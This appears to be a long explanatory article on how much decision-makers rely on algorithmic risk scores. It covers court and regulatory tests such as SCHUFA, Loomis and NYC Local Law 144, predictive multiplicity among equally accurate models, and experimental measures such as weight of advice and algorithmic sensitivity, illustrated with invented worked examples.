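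*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the idea in simulations that made different assumptions about the biases experts share. Labels that combined observed outcomes with expert decisions gave the best results in every case except the one representing the method's failure mode. Simulations suit this question because the researchers know the true outcome for everyone. Outside a simulation, they would have trouble telling whether the method was failing, because experts can agree consistently even when they all make the same mistake.

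A panel is a more convincing standard if its members work separately and don't see the score, which could otherwise influence their answers too. Even then, the answer can depend on who is on the panel. If five admissions officers vote three to two for an applicant, replacing one of the three could reverse the "correct" decision. The panel's answer also reflects its members' priorities, so a decision-maker who disagrees with it may simply value different things. When a panel is the standard, over-reliance means following the score to a different decision from the one these particular experts would have made.

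### Noise audits

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the noise audit, a method that doesn't need a correct answer. An organisation gives the same cases to several of its professionals, who judge them independently, and measures how much they disagree.

The argument for it rests on a formula. If a judgment is a number, and there is a true value, then:

Average squared error = bias² + noise²

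Bias is the gap between the average judgment and the true value. Noise is the spread of the judgments around their average, measured by the standard deviation. Suppose five judges read the same file and propose sentences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average is four years, and the square of the noise is 2. If the right sentence were four years, the average squared error would be 2, all from noise. If the right sentence were seven years, the average squared error would be 11, with 9 from bias and 2 from noise. An auditor can measure the noise without knowing the right sentence, and getting all five judges to agree on four years would reduce the average squared error by 2 in either case.

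This is a good way to find out whether a person's sentence depends on which judge they got, but it doesn't reliably detect too much reliance on a score. Suppose a tool recommends three years and all five judges adopt that sentence. Their noise falls to zero, and an auditor would report a great improvement. Yet if the court had bought a tool that recommended six years, all five would have chosen six. The judges may also have become less accurate. If the right sentence is seven years, moving everyone to three raises the error from 11 to 16, because the average judgment is now further from the truth.

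If people disagree less after seeing a score, that suggests the score has influenced them, but it doesn't show whether the influence was good. The formula also assumes that a true value exists, even if nobody knows it. When aims conflict, some disagreement between admissions officers may come from reasonable differences in priorities, and a university might want to keep it.

### "Draws strongly": the SCHUFA case

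Courts and regulators have also had to decide when a score carries too much weight, and some have done so without asking whether the score was correct. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

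Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly on that probability value". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, scoring by the German credit agency SCHUFA would fall outside the article.

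The CJEU took its evidence of strong influence from the German court that had referred the case, which had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, this finding of fact made the score a decision. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in people's protection. If the bank alone were responsible, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

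The Court did not have to decide whether OQ would have repaid the loan. Its ruling does not ban credit scores outright. Automated decisions of this kind are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The National Law Review reports that the Court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

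A bank's refusal rates can exaggerate how strongly it draws on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and would have refused 95 of those 97 anyway because of their income and debts. The score changed only two decisions. Better evidence of its influence would include the bank's written rules, especially any cut-off that staff can't override, and its decisions on similar applications with different scores. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which influence becomes strong, so a bank that refused 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants would be harder to classify.

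### "Determinative": the Loomis case

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included high scores on all three risk scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

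Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept the formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

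COMPAS predicts reoffending, but a sentence may also be meant to punish a past act or deter other people. Partly for this reason, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. When the choice is between prison and probation, deciding whether to imprison someone is nearly the same as assessing whether they are safe to supervise in the community. The court did not say how a judge should use a score for that assessment while keeping it out of the decision to imprison.

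The evidence that the score had not been determinative came mainly from the trial judge, who said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. His statement is weak evidence, because he was defending his own decision and people influenced by a number may not know it. He also compared a high score only with no score. The high score agreed with what he already thought, so removing it might well have changed nothing. He didn't say what he would have done with a low score, which would have contradicted him.

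Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She used a dictionary definition of "rely", which is to depend on something or place full confidence in it. The distinction is hard to apply in a close case, where a factor the judge gives little weight can still decide the outcome. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that a high score, other things being equal, makes a person much less likely to avoid prison.

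A trial that withholds the score at random gives better evidence of the score's influence than a judge's memory does. In Utah data from Imai and colleagues, judges released about 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the tool's output and about 24 per cent when they did. The tool evidently influenced some decisions, but an average can't show which ones, so Loomis couldn't have learned from a result like this whether the score had determined his sentence.

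### "Weighted more": New York City's hiring rule

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives this phrase a precise meaning. An employer meets the test if it does any of these:

- relies solely on the tool's output
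- uses the output as one of several criteria, "weighted more than any other criterion in the set"
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

An employer that meets the test may still use the tool, but only after an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it gives them scores above the median. In one of the rule's examples, the selection rate is 48 per cent for men and 47 per cent for women, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. The audit doesn't require anyone to check whether the people selected were good at the job, so a tool that scored a large pool of candidates at random would probably have impact ratios close to 1.

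In its *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that an early draft covered fewer tools than the law did. The draft included outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final rule covers only those that overrule them. The comparison of weights can also give odd results. A score that counts for 20 per cent meets the test if eight other criteria count for 10 per cent each, while one that counts for 45 per cent fails if an interview counts for the other 55.

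It isn't always clear what counts as one criterion, either. In the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a consultant named Brad Schneider asked how the test would apply to a combined score based 90 per cent on a structured panel interview. Interviewers determine most of such a score, even if software produces the final number.

The weights an employer states may also differ from the influence each criterion has. Suppose an employer gives the interview a weight of 50 per cent, the model's score 30 per cent and experience 20 per cent, with each marked out of 100. The finalists all have interview marks between 70 and 80 and experience marks between 60 and 70, but their model scores range from 20 to 90. Differences in interview marks can then separate two finalists' totals by at most 5 points, differences in experience by at most 2, and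 differences in model scores by up to 21. The model's score therefore largely decides who gets the job, even though the interview has a greater weight.

To show how a score was used, an investigator would want the employer's formula and the marks it gave actual candidates. Many recruiters have no formula. An investigator might infer from their past decisions how much weight they gave each criterion, but this is hard when candidates who interview well also tend to have high scores.

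The city still treated the law as in force in August 2026, when the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed the law and its rule and invited complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post their audits. The weight test adds to that difficulty. An employer that decides its score isn't the heaviest criterion doesn't have to publish an audit under this law, and a rejected candidate can't easily check whether the employer was right.

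## Equally accurate models that score the same person differently

Equally accurate models can disagree about the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers have found such disagreement in anywhere from about one in a hundred cases to nearly all of them.

### How the disagreements arise

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. Suppose the cases are people, 25 with each combination of features, and the outcome happens only to those who have exactly one of the two. A linear classifier adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a cut-off, so it can't reproduce this pattern. At best it gets three of the four groups right, which makes it 75 per cent accurate. Four classifiers achieve this, each wrong about a different group. Any two disagree about 50 people, and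 their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

Even in real data, when a prediction is yes or no, two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong. So the more mistakes two equally accurate models make, the more people they can disagree about.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe each decision in building a model as a fork, where another choice might have produced a different model of similar accuracy. The main ones are:

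- **Training cases.** Developers may use different years of records or a different random sample from the same years. The two college admissions models used the same features but slightly different historical data, and Lee and colleagues report that they gave different deciles to over 70 per cent of applicants. Retraining a model on newer records can move people's scores in the same way.
- **Features.** One team includes a person's employment history and another leaves it out.
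- **Type of model and settings.** A developer can choose a points table or a neural network, and decide how long to train it.
- **Random starting values.** Training a neural network usually begins with random numbers, which a "seed" determines. A different seed can lead to a different finished model.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that noise in the data can produce several equally good models even when developers keep the features, training data and type of model the same. If a language model does the scoring, rewording its instructions or running it again can also change the score.

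Black and colleagues leave out the choice of what to predict. A model of rearrest and a model of missed hearings will often rank defendants differently, but they predict different outcomes, so it makes little sense to call them equally accurate.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start with a baseline model, normally the one an organisation would use, and a small tolerance, ε. They count any model of the chosen type as a competing model if its error rate is at most ε above the baseline's. They allow this tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use.

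*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organisation replaced the baseline with a single competing model. In symbols, where h₀ is the baseline, h is a competing model and n is the number of people:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

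Discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the two models' predictions for person i differ and 0 if they match. The researcher can pick a different competing model for each person when computing ambiguity, but must use the same competing model for everyone when computing discrepancy.

The table below gives an invented example in which three models predict whether each of ten defendants will miss a hearing. Model A is the baseline. Each model is correct for eight of the ten defendants.

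| Defendant | Missed hearing? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models that disagree with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No | B and C |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | C |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | B |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | C |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| 6 | No | No | No | No | None |
| 7 | No | No | No | No | None |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | None |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
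| 10 | No | No | No | No | None |

Five of the ten defendants have a prediction that B or C would reverse, so ambiguity is 50 per cent. Switching from A to B changes two predictions and switching to C changes four, so discrepancy is 40 per cent. Ambiguity is the relevant measure for a defendant who wants to know whether another model would have treated them differently, and discrepancy is the relevant one for a court considering replacing its model.

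Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. In the table that limit is 2 × 20, or 40 per cent, and Model C reaches it because it shares none of Model A's mistakes. Ambiguity can go higher because it combines the disagreements of many models. In the example with four groups, each classifier errs on 25 per cent of cases, but ambiguity is 100 per cent.

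Both measures treat a prediction as yes or no, but decision-makers often see a number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adapts the measures to scores. A Rashomon set is a set of models that are nearly equal in accuracy. Ambiguity becomes the gap between the highest and lowest scores the models give each person, averaged over everyone. Someone whom three models score at 30, 35 and 50 per cent contributes 20 points to that average. Discrepancy becomes the largest average gap between any two models' scores.

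### How much disagreement researchers have found

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity in eight datasets about reoffending and missed hearings. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. In a dataset of people assessed with COMPAS, the tool from the Loomis case, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent.

These figures come from an exhaustive search for linear classifiers that contradict the baseline. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models on the same data by varying two standard settings, ambiguity was 10 per cent and discrepancy 7 per cent. The exhaustive search shows how many predictions depend in principle on the choice of model, but the lower figures are probably closer to what a developer would see when comparing ordinary models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026)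 likewise concludes that disagreement among near-equal models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

At the other extreme, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) examines forecasts of quantities that change over time, such as exchange rates. On most datasets, ambiguity was almost 100 per cent, meaning that at nearly every point, some pair of near-optimal models differed by more than half of the best model's average error. A single pair differed by that much on close to half the points.

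Random starting values alone can make models disagree substantially. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to classify five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. They called an image unstable if the 50 models didn't all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound scans.

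An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so the 50 per cent figure doesn't mean that two models would disagree about half the patients. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that two independently trained models disagree roughly as often as each is wrong, provided that the models' combined predictions are well calibrated. The ultrasound models were wrong about 11.5 per cent of the time on average, so by this rule a hospital that replaced one with another would change roughly one diagnosis in nine.

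More accurate models tended to disagree less. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for the ultrasound scans, average accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent and the share of stable images rose by 12.8 percentage points. For chest X-rays, the larger network barely changed either figure, but about 5 per cent of the images switched between stable and unstable. Black and colleagues had argued that more complex models could disagree more, even as they became more accurate. These results suggest that larger models needn't disagree more if they make fewer mistakes.

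The phrase "equally valid" in the medical study's title deserves some caution, because the study didn't show that the models were equally accurate. Accuracy on the ultrasound scans varied by as much as 16 percentage points between models of one design. Lockfisch and colleagues still treated them as indistinguishable because, with only 78 images for validation and 156 for testing, differences that large could be due to chance, but they could also be real.

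Lockfisch and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images and can detect smaller differences. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12.2 per cent of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Comparing against the best of 50 exaggerates the gap, because that model's result was probably partly due to chance. Even so, only 67.3 per cent were indistinguishable from the model they had originally tuned, so some of the instability they report probably comes from models that are slightly worse.

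### When a difference is arbitrary

Researchers disagree about what "arbitrary" means here. Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing there was a choice, and distinguish this from deliberately leaving something to chance. Jain and colleagues follow the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. A near-optimal model can't be arbitrary by that definition. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a literature review, places the arbitrariness in how developers select a model.

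These definitions are compatible with a narrower use of the word, for the difference between two scores. Both models may serve the college well, and yet nothing about an applicant may explain why one gives an 8 and the other a 5. To call that difference arbitrary, one should be able to say that:

- the two models are about equally accurate for people like this applicant, as well as overall
- neither model has relevant information about the applicant that the other lacks
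- the available outcomes don't show that either model is wrong about the group of people on whom they disagree.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that when good models disagree about a case, the case itself may be difficult. Even an arbitrary difference between their scores is therefore a reason to treat both as uncertain, though it doesn't show which score is too high.

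### Equal overall, unequal for some groups

Suppose two models are each right for 80 of 100 defendants. Model A is right for 70 of the 80 long-standing residents and 10 of the 20 newcomers. Model B is right for 64 of the residents and 16 of the newcomers. Their disagreements about newcomers aren't arbitrary, because Model B is right for 80 per cent of newcomers and Model A for 50 per cent.

Competing models can also disagree more often about some groups than others. Marx and colleagues found that competing models gave conflicting predictions of violent rearrest to 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports a different pattern for the risk of rearrest, with ambiguity of 98 per cent for Hispanic defendants, 49 per cent for white defendants and 39 per cent for African-Americans.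 Because these percentages count disagreements rather than mistakes, they don't show that one model is better for any group, but they help identify the groups for which a developer should compare the models' accuracy separately.

A developer can check that two models are equally accurate for groups large enough to measure, but not for one applicant. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains why with the example of Alice, whose risk of dying within a year an insurer wants to estimate. The insurer could compare her with people of the same age and blood pressure, or with people of the same weight, job and marital status, and each comparison may give a different answer. If the insurer matches her on everything it knows, there is nobody left to compare her with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

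### Information that only one model has

Two models may be equally accurate but use different information. Suppose Model A includes a defendant's missed hearings in other counties and Model B includes employment records. A defendant with several missed hearings elsewhere and a steady job will get a higher risk score from A than from B. The scores differ because each model uses facts about the defendant that the other lacks, and someone who knew both sets of facts could probably predict better than either model.

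The cause of a disagreement is therefore good evidence of whether it is arbitrary. Lockfisch and colleagues trained their networks on the same images, and the networks differed only in their random starting values, so no fact about a patient can explain why one network gave a diagnosis and another didn't. It is less clear whether a disagreement is arbitrary when the models use the same features but were trained on records from different years. The newer records may reflect a real change, such as a court starting to send text reminders, in which case the newer model would be the better guide to current defendants.

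People can't tell from the scores alone whether the models used the same information. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that made identical predictions for every applicant, although gender appeared in the explanations for one model, and income and tax payments appeared in those for the other.

### Using a disagreement to improve a model

Roth and colleagues argue that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially about many people unless at least one of them can be improved. Their procedure, called Reconcile, uses the disagreements to find the improvement. It needs fresh cases with known outcomes that neither model trained on, and works like this:

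1. Choose how large a gap between two scores matters (ε) and what share of people with such gaps is tolerable (α).
2. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the total, stop.
3. Divide them into those whom Model A scores higher and those whom Model B scores higher.
4. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with how often the outcome happened.
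5. For each model in each group, multiply the group's share of all cases by the square of the model's average error. Where the result is largest, shift that model's predictions for that group by the average error.
6. Return to step 2 with the corrected model.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, and the two models' estimates of the chance of a missed hearing differ by more than 10 percentage points for 200 of them. For 120 of these, Model A gives the higher estimate:

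| Group | Model A's average | Model B's average | Share who missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 whom A scores higher | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| 80 whom B scores higher | 25% | 45% | 28% |

Model A is 16 points too high in the larger group, and Model B is 17 points too high in the smaller one. When the errors are squared and weighted by group size, A's is larger (0.12 × 0.16² = 0.0031, against 0.08 × 0.17² = 0.0023). The procedure therefore subtracts 16 points from A's estimate for each of the 120 people in the larger group. This lowers A's average squared error over all 1,000 defendants by the same 0.0031, apart from rounding. The next correction might well be to Model B.

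Within each group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one average must differ from the observed rate by more than ε/2. Every correction reduces a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. When it does, both models are at least as accurate as before, and their scores differ by more than ε for less than α of people.

This seriously challenges the claim that large disagreements are arbitrary. If a court has the data to run Reconcile and doesn't, the difference between a person's two scores partly reflects errors the court could have corrected. Roth and colleagues say that earlier researchers found so much disagreement because they considered only models of a fixed type, such as linear classifiers. A corrected model might not be the same type as the original, which may be a drawback for a tool like the Public Safety Assessment that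 people can calculate by hand.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), so halving α multiplies it by eight. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. If a court will accept gaps of more than 10 points for up to 20 per cent of people, α and ε are both 0.1 and the formula gives 100,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. That is still several times the number of applicants in the college admissions experiment, though fewer cases might be enough in practice.

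Reconcile's usefulness depends as much on the kind of outcome as on the number of cases. A court can run it only on defendants it released, because no one can observe what the others would have done. Reconciling two admissions models would only bring them closer to admissions officers' earlier decisions.

Even with perfect records, Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will mostly agree, not that their scores will be correct. Rain records, for example, can't show whether each day had a 50 per cent chance of rain or whether the wet days were fixed at random in advance. In an example from Roth and colleagues, two reconciled models still disagree about 1 per cent of people, including an imagined person called Kasey. They suggest that an organisation could send these cases to a panel of experts or use the more favourable score, because there are so few of them.

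*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) applies the procedure to five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, to choose between competing models and to reduce their disagreements. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* extends it from two models to a larger set by reconciling the models in pairs.

### Similar scores, different decisions

Two models can give a person nearly the same probability and still lead to different decisions. If a hospital treats everyone whose estimated chance of illness is above 50 per cent, a patient whom one model puts at 49 per cent and another at 51 per cent will be treated only if the hospital uses the second model. Estimates of 70 and 95 per cent would both lead to treatment, even though they are much further apart. In Allegheny County, the difference between a score of 17 and a score of 18 can determine whether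 the screener sees a number or a high-risk alert.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that Reconcile can make decisions worse. The table applies their proof to two patients, one healthy and one ill. The hospital again treats anyone whose score is above 50 per cent.

| Model | Estimate for healthy patient | Estimate for ill patient | Average squared error | Wrong decisions |
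|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45% (no treatment) | 35% (no treatment) | 0.3125 | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | 55% (treatment) | 45% (no treatment) | 0.3025 | 2 of 2 |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 55% (treatment) | 45% (no treatment) | 0.3025 | 2 of 2 |

Model 1's average estimate is 40 per cent, but half the patients are ill, so Reconcile adds 10 points to both estimates. The two models now agree completely and Model 1's squared error is lower, but the hospital treats the healthy patient and misses the ill one.

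Du and colleagues propose a different procedure, ReDCal, which finds cases where the models recommend different actions. It corrects one model's average prediction for those cases, then recalibrates that model separately for each action it recommends. They tested it with two neural networks that classified skin lesions with about 88 per cent accuracy. ReDCal reduced losses from wrong decisions more than Reconcile did, but it reduced squared error less.

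To use ReDCal, a developer has to know in advance how serious each kind of mistake is, or at least have a list of possible answers. A hospital with a fixed treatment rule could provide this information. An admissions officer who weighs the score against an essay and the needs of the class usually has no such rule, so the developer can't tell from the models' predictions alone which disagreements would change the officer's decision.

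## Weight on a score measured by changing the score

When two models disagree about an applicant, the disagreement matters to the applicant only if the score shown to the decision-maker affects the decision. Researchers can measure this effect without knowing the right answer. They can compare a person's judgments before and after they see the score, or they can change the score and see whether the decisions change too.

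### Weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure the effect of advice on a numerical estimate by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 km of the 100 km between their guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 400 km would give 0, and adopting the advice would give 1. A final answer of 380 km would give −0.2 because the person moved away from the advice, and 520 km would give 1.2 because they went past it.

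The measure doesn't use the true distance, but it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it is unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 400 km, receives advice of 402 km and ends at 410 km has a weight of 5.

Researchers often reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can distort the average and hide how strongly the advice affected people. Other researchers use only the size of the change and ignore its direction. A final answer of 350 km then gets the same weight as one of 450 km, although the first moves away from the advice.

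Experiments of this kind typically find an average weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which the average was about 0.54 for general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk. An average can hide differences between people. If 30 people out of 100 adopt the advice completely and 70 ignore it, the average is 0.3, although nobody moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice.

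The formula needs a first estimate because a person's final answer can be close to the advice even if the advice didn't change it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments in which people predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000 and two people finish at $950,000. One had already guessed $950,000 and didn't change it, so the weight is 0. The other first guessed $500,000, then moved $450,000 of the $500,000 gap between that guess and the model's prediction, so the weight is 0.9.

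Even when a study records a first estimate, some of the change in a person's answer may have nothing to do with the advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with AI predictions. In their statistical model, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and somewhat more under time pressure than without it. But an expert who moved from 40 to 50 per cent might have done so without the AI, simply by looking again.

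An experimenter can avoid this problem, as in a test of anchoring, by showing a random half of the experts a prediction of 60 per cent and the rest a prediction of 30 per cent for the same image, then comparing the two groups' answers. This method also doesn't need a first estimate, which is useful in admissions, where officers see the decile as they read the file, never record an earlier opinion, and make a final decision of yes or no instead of giving a number.

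### Why a correlation doesn't show influence

Applicants with high scores nearly always get in more often, even if nobody used the scores. Finding this pattern in past decisions therefore doesn't show how much weight the scores had.

Suppose 100 applicants have strong files and 100 have weak ones. A model gives a high score to 80 of the strong applicants and 20 of the weak ones. An officer who never sees the scores admits half of the strong applicants and a tenth of the weak ones, regardless of score:

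| | Strong files | Weak files | Total admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants with high scores | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 |
| 100 applicants with low scores | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 |

High scorers are more than twice as likely to be admitted, even though the scores influenced no decisions. This is because the scores and the decisions were both based on the same files. The correlation should be especially strong for an admissions model, because its developers trained it to predict officers' decisions.

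A researcher could compare only applicants with similar grades and courses. This would help, but officers also read recommendation letters, which the models in the college admissions experiment didn't use. If strong letters tend to go with high scores, officers who respond to the letters will still appear to follow the scores.

Lee and colleagues found that admission rates in their experiment rose with the displayed decile. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that this established the scores as "consequential inputs" to admissions. That claim is too strong, because the same pattern would have appeared if no officer had looked at the score. Ibrahim and colleagues point out the same weakness in studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system.

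### Having a score and seeing a particular score

An experiment can vary either whether the decision-maker sees a score or which score they see. In the bail trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, judges saw the tool's output in some cases and not in others. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, every application came with a score from one of two models, chosen at random.

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. The table shows invented admission rates for similar applicants at two colleges. When a college uses scores, half of these applicants receive a 5 and half receive an 8.

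| | No score | Officer sees 5 | Officer sees 8 | Effect of having a score | Effect of seeing 8 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 10% | 14% | 14% | +4 points | 0 |
| College B | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0 | +6 points |

At College A, perhaps any score prompts officers to look at the file again, and a second look helps these applicants. The choice of model makes no difference to them. At College B, an applicant's chance of admission is nearly twice as high with an 8 as with a 5. But a trial that withheld scores at random would find the same overall admission rate with and without them, and the college might wrongly conclude that scores didn't matter.

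### Algorithmic sensitivity

Lee and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as the average effect on the decision of showing the more favourable score instead of the less favourable one for the same individual. Write Y(H) for the decision that would follow the higher score and Y(L) for the one that would follow the lower score. Each equals 1 for a favourable decision, such as admission, and 0 for an unfavourable one. Then:

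Algorithmic sensitivity = average of [Y(H) − Y(L)]

If 40 per cent of decisions would be favourable with the higher score and 30 per cent with the lower, the sensitivity is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The formula doesn't refer to a correct decision, and neither model has to be accurate. (The word has a different meaning in medicine, where a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects.)

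For any one applicant, Y(H) − Y(L) is 0 if the decision would be the same with either score, 1 if only the higher score would get the applicant in, and −1 if only the lower score would. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, ten would get in with either score, 80 with neither, seven only with the higher score and three only with the lower. The sensitivity is the average of these values, (7 − 3)/100, or 0.04. Ten decisions depend on the score, but the three negative values cancel three of the positive ones.

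Nobody can observe both Y(H) and Y(L) for the same applicant, because the college makes only one decision. Researchers therefore have to estimate the average by comparing similar groups.

### Randomising the model

Lee and colleagues calculated two scores for each applicant, using two similarly accurate models, and randomly chose which one the officer saw. Each applicant therefore received a real prediction from a model that the university could reasonably have used. They reject the more obvious experiment, randomly showing the officer a good or bad score, as unethical because it would deliberately disadvantage some applicants.

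This randomises the model and not the height of the score, so one more step is needed. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two models' scores for an applicant, and let W be 0 if the officer sees Model 1's score and 1 if the officer sees Model 2's. When the scores are the same, the applicant can't help to estimate sensitivity. The remaining applicants form the disagreement set, which has two strata:

- If S₁ > S₂, the officer sees the higher score when W = 0.
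- If S₂ > S₁, the officer sees the higher score when W = 1.

Within each stratum, chance alone decides who has the higher score on display. Applicants with the higher score on display and those with the lower one are therefore alike on average in everything else, including the quality of their letters. The difference between their admission rates estimates the effect of the higher score in that stratum:

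Sensitivity where S₁ > S₂ = (admission rate when W = 0) − (admission rate when W = 1)

Sensitivity where S₂ > S₁ = (admission rate when W = 1) − (admission rate when W = 0)

The overall sensitivity is the average of these two figures, weighted by each stratum's share of the disagreement set.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants. The models give the same decile to 400 of them, which leaves 600.

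| Stratum | Admissions when officer sees higher score | Admissions when officer sees lower score | Difference | Share of disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scores higher (360 applicants) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 5 points | 0.6 |
| Model 2 scores higher (240 applicants) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 21 of 120 (17.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.4 |

The sensitivity is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 4 percentage points.

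Comparing the models without separating the strata would understate how much the scores affected decisions. Of the 300 applicants in the disagreement set whose officers saw Model 1's score, 48 got in (16 per cent), compared with 42 of the 300 whose officers saw Model 2's (14 per cent). The gap is only 2 percentage points because each model gives the higher score to some applicants and the lower score to others. If the strata had been the same size and the effect had been the same in both, the gap would have been zero however much the scores affected decisions.

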